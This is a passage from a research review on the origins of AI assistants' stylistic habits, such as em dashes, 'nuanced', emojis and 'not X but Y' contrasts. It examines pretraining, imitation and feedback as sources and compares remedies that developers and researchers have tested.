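If a habit comes mainly from pretraining, the base model should show it at close to the assistant's rate when continuing a similar text. The base models studied do not use the word "nuanced" or the name "Elias" at close to the assistants' rates. Newer base models are harder to interpret because the web now contains many answers written by assistants. A base model trained only on text from before late 2022 would provide a cleaner comparison.

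### How the sources combine

Pretraining, imitation and feedback can each increase the effect of the others. Suppose a phrase appears in 0.5% of a base model's answers, and a judge chooses the answer containing it 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, one round of preference training raises the rate to 3.6%. If SFT on another model's answers first raises the rate to 5%, the same preference raises it to 28%. Feedback adds about 3 percentage points in the first case and 23 in the second, although the judge is equally biased in both. There is therefore no single figure for the share of the habit that comes from feedback.

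These sources can also act in sequence across generations of models. Human raters may reward a phrase in one assistant, whose answers then become SFT examples for a second model. If the first assistant later judges the second model's answers, it may favour the phrase again. Replacing the judge would then slow the habit's growth but would not remove what the second model had already copied.

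## How developers find and remove unwanted habits

Developers can try to remove a verbal tic by changing the reward, the example answers, how the finished model chooses words, or its instructions. Some of these changes also help identify the cause. If the habit fades after developers remove a reward and change nothing else, the reward was probably reinforcing it. Many remedies provide less clear evidence. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblin words and also filtered those words out of its training data, so either change could have caused a later drop in their use. Instructing a model to avoid a word provides even weaker evidence, because the instruction can work whatever the word's origin.

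### Monitoring during training

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Most of the reward came from a model trained on human annotators' choices, so an AI judge was not necessary to produce the habits the paper reports.

The developers wrote small programs that each measure one "artifact feature" of an answer. Some return yes or no, such as whether the answer contains "I feel like", and others return a number, such as the count of emojis. They compare the results in three places:

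- In preference data, they compare chosen answers with rejected ones.
- When a reward model selects answers to reuse as training examples, they compare the selected answers with the discarded ones.
- They measure the model's own answers after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, to see which stage changed a feature.

The developers also filter out pairs of answers that differ in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to use these features as shortcuts.

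Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. A measure of how deeply users engaged also fell by 2.9%. The developers changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and emoji use came down, but the share of answers with an emoji was still more than three times as high in the last version as in the first.

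To test the reward model's role directly, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward the emojis themselves. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the assistant model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward model may instead have favoured a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis. Deleting emojis from the earlier turns as well would help separate the two explanations, but they do not report such a test.

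The developers tried to reduce repeated phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" by running a correction program over both the SFT examples and the conversations used in reinforcement learning. Repeated phrases in conversations with users fell by 60%. This suggests that the training text had helped sustain the habit, though it doesn't show which of the two sources mattered more.

### Retraining the reward model

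Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models that often disagreed with people about length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each of these features, they found training pairs in which neither answer had it, then had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. With jargon, for example, the reward model was trained to keep rejecting the losing answer after GPT-4o had filled it with technical terms. The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

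Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The gap between how often models and people chose the altered answers halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The new pairs always penalised the feature, although the original models had chosen lists about as often as people did and flattery less often than people did.

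New labels can therefore change these preferences, but this does not prove that the original labels created them, because new labels could counteract a preference from any source.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept the existing training pairs and changed only how much each one counted in training. They used RM-Bench, a test that presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. For each training pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would affect the reward model's errors when style favoured the correct answer, the incorrect answer, or neither. They then calculated weights that should make the model rely less on style, and retrained it.

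| RM-Bench comparison | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the richer style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Wrong answer has the richer style | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The model gained about as much accuracy where style was misleading as it lost where style was helpful, as one would expect if it had been using style as a shortcut. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent check. Accuracy on that benchmark fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

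The new weights also made the model much worse at judging answers to safety questions that an assistant should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced most of this damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. The weights reduced style bias in smaller and larger models of the same family and had a partial effect on a Llama model. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from the training pairs rather than from one model's quirks.

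### Editing the reward model's calculation

Fein and colleagues' method, mechanistic reward shaping, needs no retraining. It edits h, the list of numbers that represents an answer inside the reward model, just before the model turns it into a score. To find the part of h that registers length, Fein and colleagues took correct answers to mathematics questions and had a model write longer versions of them. They subtracted the average h of the short answers from that of the long ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p. Before scoring any new answer, they subtract the part of h that lies along p:

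h_new = h − (p · h) p

If h is (2, 1) and p is (0.6, 0.8), then p · h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2p, or (1.2, 1.6), from h gives h_new = (0.8, −0.6). h_new has no component along p, so information the model encoded only in that direction can no longer affect the score.

Editing the older OpenAssistant reward model reduced the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. Across five reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Developers of several newer models had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The same edit also reduced this bias against long answers.

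These results show that the direction accounted for much of the older model's preference for length. Fein and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to select the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train an assistant on the corrected rewards.

On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models showed sycophancy by favoring a user's wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues also list the preference for particular models' styles among the biases this method does not easily remove.

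Formatting may be easier to isolate. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features inside a reward model that are associated with style and suppresses them while the model scores an answer. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's misleading comparisons by an average of 7.3 points while preserving overall performance.

### Using an AI judge against "AI flavor"

AI feedback can also help remove unwanted habits. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make short Chinese essays by a 0.6-billion-parameter model sound less artificial. Complaints about the essays included formulaic contrasts, too many formal connectives and repetition. Three attempts to use information about speech failed, as did a reward built from 18 measurable features of the text. An AI judge comparing the essays that this reward rated highest and lowest preferred the highest-rated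 ones 62.5% of the time, which was too close to chance to be convincing in such a small test. The judge's reasons included coherence and factual accuracy, which the features did not measure.

Qian then trained directly on the judge's choices. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, first had to qualify on pairs with a known answer, and it chose correctly in all 16. Two separate copies of the judge then read each pair of candidate essays in opposite orders, and only pairs on which they agreed became training data. These checks make careless or position-dependent labels less likely, but they do not show that the judge's preferences match readers' preferences.

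The first round used DPO on 89 pairs. In 24 comparisons on eight held-out prompts, the trained model beat the original 18 times, lost twice and tied four times. Counting a tie as half a win gives a "soft" win rate of (18 + 2) / 24, or 0.833. Repetition, the fault the judge had mentioned most often, disappeared. The same AI judge decided these comparisons, so the result partly measures how well the model had learned its preferences. Qian has not confirmed that people agree with the judge's verdicts.

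Training on 240 pairs revealed that the model's essays were also getting too short. The prompts specified about 300 characters, but the median length fell from 237 for the original model to 151 after the first round and 75 after training on the larger set. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which its copies agreed. Training only on pairs whose essays differed by at most 30 characters still gave a median of 121, probably because a conversational style tends to be brief.

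Qian's repair adds imitation of the chosen essays to the training loss:

loss = DPO loss − w · (average log-probability per token of the chosen essay)

With w at 0.3, the median length rose to 173 characters, but the model lost its improvement in style. With w at 0.1, the median was 156 characters, and the soft win rate against the original model was 0.771. In a direct comparison, the judge rated the repaired model about as good as the first-round model.

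The model in training wrote all the candidate essays, so it could not have copied the judge's prose. The shortening is therefore good evidence that a judge can pass on an unintended preference through its choices alone. A comparison group trained on human or random labels would strengthen the evidence, since DPO itself can affect length.

### Turning down "this is not X, it is Y"

Boggia compares Claude with human texts in seven genres and also includes promotional text, but only from the models. The table shows how many times per 10,000 English words the texts use epanorthosis, the classical name for a self-correction such as "this is not X, it is Y".

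| Genre | Human texts | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Promotional text | No data | 26.4 |

In speeches, the larger Claude models used the figure of speech more often. Haiku, the smallest, had 15 uses, about the human rate, while Sonnet had 37 and Opus 46. Boggia therefore aims to match the human rate in each genre instead of removing the figure everywhere.

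The measured human rates may be too high, however. When annotators checked a similar detector on Italian text, 82% of its hits in model writing were genuine, compared with only 17% in human writing, because people often use the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English detector makes similar mistakes, the models' excess is larger than it appears in the table, and matching the measured human rate would leave too many of these sentences.

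Boggia tested several remedies on Italian speeches, promotional texts and arguments. The tests used different models and prompts, so only the before and after figures within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Uses per 10,000 words before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, arguments | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 |
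| Write six answers, keep the one with the fewest uses | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Ask for a second, affirmative draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on plain answers from 797 pairs | 75.4 | 1.7 |

After DPO, the model ranked the plain answer above the emphatic one, but its own writing did not become plainer. This can happen because DPO only has to widen the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, and it can do that mainly by making the rejected answer less likely. Qian's DPO succeeded with fewer pairs, perhaps because both essays in each pair came from the model itself. SFT avoids the problem by training the model to write the plain answer.

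The SFT version used LoRA, so Boggia could vary the strength of the added parameters. At three-quarters strength, the rate in arguments fell from 51.3 to 12.3, close to the measured human rate of 12. The rate in speeches had already dropped to zero at half strength, but the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength. Boggia used only two prompts per genre and did not measure whether the plainer texts kept their meaning. The success of SFT is not evidence that the habit came from SFT, because new examples can override a habit learned at any stage of training.

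### Blocking phrases as the model writes

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, search a model's writing for overused phrases and then block them. When a banned phrase appears, their sampler goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The number s sets the strength of the ban. With s at 0.2, a banned word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. When a user asks for an essay on tapestry, the word "tapestry" can still appear if every alternative is much less likely. The method can also block sentence patterns, and it eliminated "it's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small Qwen model. But with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 banned patterns, it slowed generation by 69–96%.

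To avoid this drawback, Paech and colleagues also trained the model itself to avoid the banned phrases, adjusting only the token where an unwanted phrase would begin. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the model learns to prefer "Nadia" or "Freya" to "Elara". In Gemma 3 12B, this removed 83–92% of the banned patterns and left writing quality almost unchanged. DPO removed 80–82%, but quality fell from 67.8 to between 54.6 and 63.0 on a 100-point scale. AI judges gave these scores, so human readers might rate the damage differently. Neither method changes the original reward, so further training with that reward could bring the phrases back.

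### The limits of instructions

An instruction in a system prompt, such as Anthropic's against "genuinely", is the quickest remedy to apply and withdraw, and Boggia's results show that it can work well. A one-line instruction told the models to avoid a figure of speech and to write affirmatively. Sonnet and Opus then stopped using the figure completely, and Haiku used it about half as often.

Bans work less well when the model is already inclined to use the word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5 7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and forbade that word. The fitted chance of breaking the ban was

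P(violation) = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

where P₀ is the probability of the word without the ban. This gives about 6% when P₀ is 0.1 and 39% when it is 0.9. In 27% of the cases where the ban failed, mentioning the word had made it more probable. More often, the instruction simply reduced the probability too little. Rana tested one small model on single words, so the rates may not apply to larger models or to phrases in prose. Longer texts do give a model more chances to slip. If an essay has 20 places where a banned phrase would fit, and the model independently uses it in 5% of them, 64% of essays will contain the phrase.

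An instruction can also be too narrow and leave other habits in place. Freeburg told 12 models to write in flowing prose without markdown. Headings, bullets and bold text almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1's em dashes fell only from 10.62 to 9.1 per 1,000 words. Its use of dashes did not rise, so these figures don't show the model replacing lists with dashes. When Freeburg banned em dashes explicitly, some models still used them. Freeburg sees this persistence as support for the theory that the dashes come from markdown.

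### How one tic can replace another

Banning one habit can make another more common because the model has to write something else instead. Suppose a model ends 40% of its paragraphs with a corrective contrast, 20% with a grand metaphor and 40% with a plain statement. If a filter blocks the contrast and the other two keep their relative probabilities, metaphors rise from 20% to 33% of endings.

Further training can make the replacement habit more common if emphasis in general earns a higher reward. If metaphors score 0.2 higher than plain endings and β is 0.1, one more round would raise metaphors from 33% to 79% under the amplification formula. Removing the reward for emphasis would stop this growth, whereas penalising metaphors too might only lead the model to use a third device.

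The experiments give only partial evidence of such replacement. Qian's model stopped repeating itself but began writing much shorter essays, which is a new fault but not a substitute phrase. Paech and colleagues' token-level training kept vocabulary diversity at 95–102% of its original level, whereas DPO reduced it to 74–91%. The model with token-level training therefore probably did not settle on a few substitutes. A more direct test would repeat the original search for overused phrases on the corrected model, including phrases that were not on the first list.

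## Whether a model family's style can be traced to its feedback method

If AI feedback gives a model family its style, the family's members should write alike and differ from models trained with other feedback. The style should also last as long as the developer keeps the method. Models from different companies do write in recognisably different ways. However, some of the difference exists before any preference training, and individual habits appear and disappear between versions of the same family.

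### How well a program can tell models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 answers from each model to train a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. On another 1,000 answers per model, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

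To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting alone, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
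| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words lowers accuracy so little that word choice alone must be enough to identify most answers. The new classifier was trained on paraphrases, so its result doesn't show that the original phrases survived the rewriting. It could have used whatever the rewriting left unchanged, such as which points an answer includes and how much detail it gives. A signature therefore includes more than habitual words and phrases, and explaining where those come from would account for only part of it.

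Current models can name the developer of the model that wrote a text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models a single story, news article or opinion piece by one of 34 models and asked which model had written it, without listing the candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but its accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight developers. Texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were usually mistaken for Claude's, and those by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

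Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, may explain these mistakes. If so, Kimi writes like Claude because it was trained on Claude's outputs, whatever feedback Moonshot used. The mistakes may also occur because Opus 5.5 recognizes the styles of the three largest developers best and defaults to one of them when it can't identify the source.

### Signatures without preference training

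Sun and colleagues ran the same test on the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. A classifier identified which model had written a text 87.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the instruction-following versions and 25% for guessing. The families therefore differed before any training on feedback, presumably because of their pretraining. The first two figures are not strictly comparable, because the base models continued web text while the instruction-following versions answered questions.

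Later training seems to add most to the signature where the base models are alike. The classifier separated the Llama and Qwen base models 81.7% of the time and their instruction-following versions 97.8% of the time. Formatting alone was enough to identify the instruction-following models 77.7% of the time, but the base models only 38.5% of the time. The later training included both example answers and preferences, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

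Sun and colleagues ran two further experiments that isolate the effect of example answers. In the first, they fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% before and 50% for guessing. In the second, they fine-tuned copies of one Qwen base model on answers by either Llama or Gemma, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Training on example answers, without any judge, can nearly erase the difference between two families or create one between identical models.

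### A style that no judge asked for

Style may also come from rewarding models for getting checkable problems right. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models and counted constructions that make reading harder. These include nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), strings of three or more nouns, and lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"). They also machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back to see whether the same content could be worded more plainly.

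All nine of the larger, more recent models, including Claude, GPT, GLM and Kimi models, used more inanimate subjects and rare word combinations than human writers. Most also used more of the other difficult constructions, but the amounts varied considerably between families. The small Llama models and the base and Instruct versions of OLMo were closest to student essays on several measures, while OLMo's reasoning model resembled the larger models.

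Clark and colleagues suspect that developers reward correct answers while limiting length, which favours dense prose. They tested part of this idea by training a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. They rewarded correctness and penalised length. Each event had two correct wordings, and one was usually shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that".

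Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty tested made the model choose the shorter wording more than 98% of the time in the two "that" constructions used for training. With a KL penalty, the shift was more gradual. The model also began to omit "that" in constructions not used in training. Its wording changed in only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the KL penalty.

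A reward can therefore create a stylistic habit even when no person or AI judge has expressed a view on style. The experiment used an artificial task and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Clark and colleagues could not observe the training of the commercial models. Their explanation is plausible for dense prose but does not obviously explain stock reassurance or praise.

### Habits that change between versions

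At the marketing agency Graphite, Druck compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 written by nine models on the same topics. He counted a word, phrase or sentence pattern as a "tell" if a model used it at least twice as often as the human writers did. About 65% of the tells belonged to only one of the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, which confirms that the families differ. But of all the tells found in GPT-5.6 Sol or its successor GPT-6 Astra, only 45% occurred in both.

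In October 2026, Druck added Claude Opus 5.5 to the comparison, using 9,974 of the topics. The table combines this update with figures from Franzen (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 |
| Difference from human word use (0 means none) | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Ornate prose, scored by Opus 5 from 0 to 100 | 16.75 | 10.57 |
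| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 |

Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as human writers do, but Opus 5.5 uses them far less often. GPT-6 Astra uses them 95% less often than GPT-5 did, which is also well below the human rate. "Is genuinely" was 26 times as common in Opus 5 as in Opus 5.5, while "can help you" is eight times as common in Opus 5.5 as it was in Opus 5. Astra's overall word use is slightly further from human writing than its predecessor's was.

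The testing company Artificial Analysis found a similar drop in another Claude model, according to 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company asked Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same 900 questions without a system prompt. Fable 5.1 averaged 6.4 em dashes per answer, while Fable 5.2 averaged about one per 20 answers. Fable 5.2's answers were also 43% shorter, but that explains little of the drop, since em dashes per word still fell by more than 98%. When the two versions were compared on which sounded more natural, Fable 5.2 had an estimated 25% chance of winning, so removing the dashes did not make the prose more natural overall.

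Clark and colleagues also found that, within the Claude family, Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult constructions across chats, code and essays. In eight of these, the 95% intervals did not overlap.

Contemporary models from one developer can also differ in style. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a programmer's blog post, describes a coding session in which the comments changed from em dashes to double hyphens after a switch from a Fable model to Opus 5. Counting only em dashes would suggest that the habit had disappeared, although Opus 5 still interrupted sentences in the same way.

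These swings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the feedback method determines a model family's style. If AI feedback itself caused Claude's em dashes, they should have lasted as long as Anthropic used it. A 99% drop between two versions would then mean that the company had largely abandoned the method. Anthropic more likely changed something within its existing training.

That change could still have involved an AI judge. If training reached the optimum with β at 0.1, the amplification formula implies that a reward penalty of about 0.53 per dash would produce the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in one round. For that penalty, a judge would only need to choose the version without the dash in 63% of otherwise equal pairs. Anthropic could equally have removed dashes from the example answers or penalised them with a simple program. Druck told Franzen that he suspects developers test for well-known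 tells and try to remove them, but the counts can't show how. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic has not said which training change was responsible.

The swings also leave open whether some part of each family's style is more stable. Opus 5.5 can recognise its own family's texts even though so many phrases change, but it may have learned the habits of several versions separately. Researchers could train a classifier on texts from older Claude, GPT and Gemini models and test it only on texts from their successors. If it could still identify the families well after the researchers removed punctuation and the best-known phrases, some less visible part of the style would have persisted.

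### The same tics in unrelated models

A tic shared by different companies' models cannot be used to tell one family from another. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* discusses an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist about fiction by DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. Both models favoured what the essay calls the "eyeball kick", a flashy phrase that immediately catches the reader's attention. Their examples include "emotions dyed and draped over sentences" and "the jar of Sam's laughter", which both treat something intangible as a physical object.

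There are several ways in which the two models could have acquired this habit:

- They may have learned it from the same kinds of human writing during pretraining.
- One may have copied text by the other or its relatives, or both may have trained on answers by some third model.
- The people or models grading their stories may have rewarded what impresses a reader at first sight.
- Different AI judges may have had similar tastes, since Kohli found that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes.

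Sun and colleagues provide some evidence of a common style, but not of how it arose. They trained a classifier on the answers of all but one model, then used it to assign the remaining model's answers to one of the others. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also assigned 76.0% of the answers by DeepSeek-V3, a relative of R1, to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of model-written text. The classifier had to choose one of the available models, so the results show which was most similar but don't prove that one copied another.

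Even if R1 and the OpenAI model were both trained with feedback from AI judges, that would not show that the judges caused the stylistic quirk the two models share. Showing this would require comparing them with models trained on the same stories but graded by equally careful people.

### Four grades of evidence

The studies of style differ in how many other explanations they rule out. The table lists them from the weakest evidence about feedback to the strongest.

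| Grade | What researchers compare | Examples | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation across families | Finished models from different developers | Sun and colleagues, Desai and colleagues, Druck | Any other difference in data or training |
| 2. Comparison of training stages | One model before and after a stage | Nik Khah and Bahreini, Karouzos and colleagues | Other changes made during the same stage |
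| 3. Audit of a reward signal | Labels or scores for answers with and without a habit | OpenAI, Findeis and colleagues | Something that accompanies the habit, or another source during training |
| 4. Controlled swap | Copies of one model trained on human or AI labels | Lee and colleagues | Chance differences between training runs |

A correlation between feedback method and style across model families is weak evidence that the method causes the style, because developers differ in many other ways. Claude is known for being trained with a constitution and AI feedback, but Anthropic also chooses its own web text, example answers and penalties. Comparing three or four large families cannot separate these influences, however many articles researchers collect from each.

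Comparing training stages at least keeps the developer and the pretraining constant. In OLMo-2 and Zephyr, most of the increase in predictability occurred during SFT. However, this comparison cannot separate influences within a stage. OLMo 3's Instruct model lost variety during DPO, but researchers would have to repeat that stage with labels from another source to attribute the loss to AI judging.

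Clark and colleagues found that the difficult constructions were more common in OLMo's Instruct model than in its base model, and most common in its reasoning model. According to Karouzos and colleagues, however, the Instruct model's SFT began from the reasoning model, so the results are weaker evidence about the effect of successive training stages than that order suggests. Something in the different training recipes affects how common the constructions are, but the order of the results does not identify it.

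Researchers can look for the source of a model's style by auditing the feedback itself. The clearest case is OpenAI's investigation of why its models mentioned goblins so often, although the company did not disclose whether people or a model had supplied the preferences behind the reward.

Audits can also make an explanation less likely. Findeis and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters tended to choose answers with more structured formatting (0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1) and more words (0.16), and slightly disfavoured answers that ended with a follow-up question (−0.03). Votes like these are an unlikely source of models' habit of ending with a question, although other human raters may have different tastes. The scores only measure correlation, and the researchers did not train a model on the votes to see which habits it developed.

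Older audits sometimes disagree with newer ones. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared how people and GPT-3.5 ranked the same answers. A second group of human annotators agreed with the reference labels 62.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 agreed with them 60.5% of the time. Neither the people nor the model preferred longer answers, unlike the raters and GPT-4 Turbo in the later data that Findeis and colleagues examined. An audit's findings therefore apply only to the judge, instructions and answers it tested, and a developer's own reward signal may be quite different.

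### Swapping the labeller

A short literature search found no experiment that swapped human labels for AI labels, kept everything else the same, and systematically measured the resulting style, though one may exist. The comparison by Lee and colleagues comes closest, because their human-trained and AI-trained assistants started from the same model and used the same prompts and answer pairs.

However, they compared style only by reading some of the summaries. They noticed that the two assistants often wrote similar summaries, and called for a more systematic analysis of the differences they did see. The summaries are also perhaps 30 words each, too short to show much use of favourite transitions, stock endings or a paragraph rhythm.

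Lee and colleagues replaced their large AI judge with one the same size as the model being trained. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large judge was used. The researchers could have compared the two sets of summaries to see whether different AI judges produce different styles, but they reported only the preferences.

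Researchers have tested the rival explanations more directly than the claim about AI feedback. Sun and colleagues changed only the source of the example answers and measured whether the students' texts became distinguishable. Clark and colleagues changed only the length penalty and measured which constructions the model chose. A study of feedback could do the same by changing only the labels.

Such a study would need several training runs for each set of labels. Clark and colleagues trained the small Qwen model repeatedly without a length penalty or a KL penalty, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The runs ended up choosing the short wording anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. If researchers trained just one model on human labels and one on AI labels, they could easily mistake such a chance difference for an effect of the judge, even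 if they collected more answers from each model.

Labelling errors also need to be equally common in the human and AI labels. Suppose an AI judge favours a phrase 70% of the time, and so do people when they pay attention, but people choose at random in a quarter of pairs. The human labels will then favour the phrase only 65% of the time, which reduces its reward advantage from 0.85 to 0.62. With β at 0.1, one round multiplies the phrase's odds by about 4,800 under the AI labels and 490 under the human labels. The AI-trained model would have the stronger habit even though both kinds of judge had the same preference. Collecting several human labels for each pair, or adding random errors to the AI labels, would make the comparison fairer.

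The researchers could train a classifier to distinguish models trained on human labels from those trained on AI labels, and test it on runs it had not seen. As a baseline, they should check how well a classifier separates groups of runs that used the same labels. If classifiers separated those groups no better than chance but identified the label source of new runs 80% of the time, that would be good evidence that changing the labeller had changed the style. The researchers could then compare counts of particular habits, at equal answer length, to see whether the difference resembled the style that readers recognise.

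### What developers would have to disclose

An experiment on open models could show what AI feedback is able to do. Finding out what it did in Claude, GPT or Gemini would also require information from the developers:

- **Labels:** how many came from people, from each AI judge and from automatic checks, for each type of task.
- **Judging instructions:** the prompts, rubrics and principles that the judges received, including which version of a constitution and how much of it.
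- **Example answers:** which people or models wrote them, and which phrases the developer filtered out.
- **Style penalties:** any reward or penalty for length, punctuation, formatting or particular words.
- **Counts by stage:** how often the habit appeared in the base model and after SFT, preference training and later reinforcement learning.
- **Rewards:** the average score for answers with and without the habit, compared within the same prompt, and the strength of the KL penalty.
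- **Changes between versions:** which of these the developer altered, and the results of any runs that altered only one.

Some companies already collect such counts, as Meta did for emojis and OpenAI did for mentions of goblins. A developer could publish them without releasing its model or its users' conversations.

Measuring Claude's em dash rate after each training stage would narrow down why it dropped. If the rate was already near zero after SFT, the example answers were probably responsible. If it fell only during reinforcement learning, researchers could check how dashes were rewarded and whether those rewards came from an AI judge, human labels or an explicit penalty. Retraining with only that reward removed would show whether it caused the drop.
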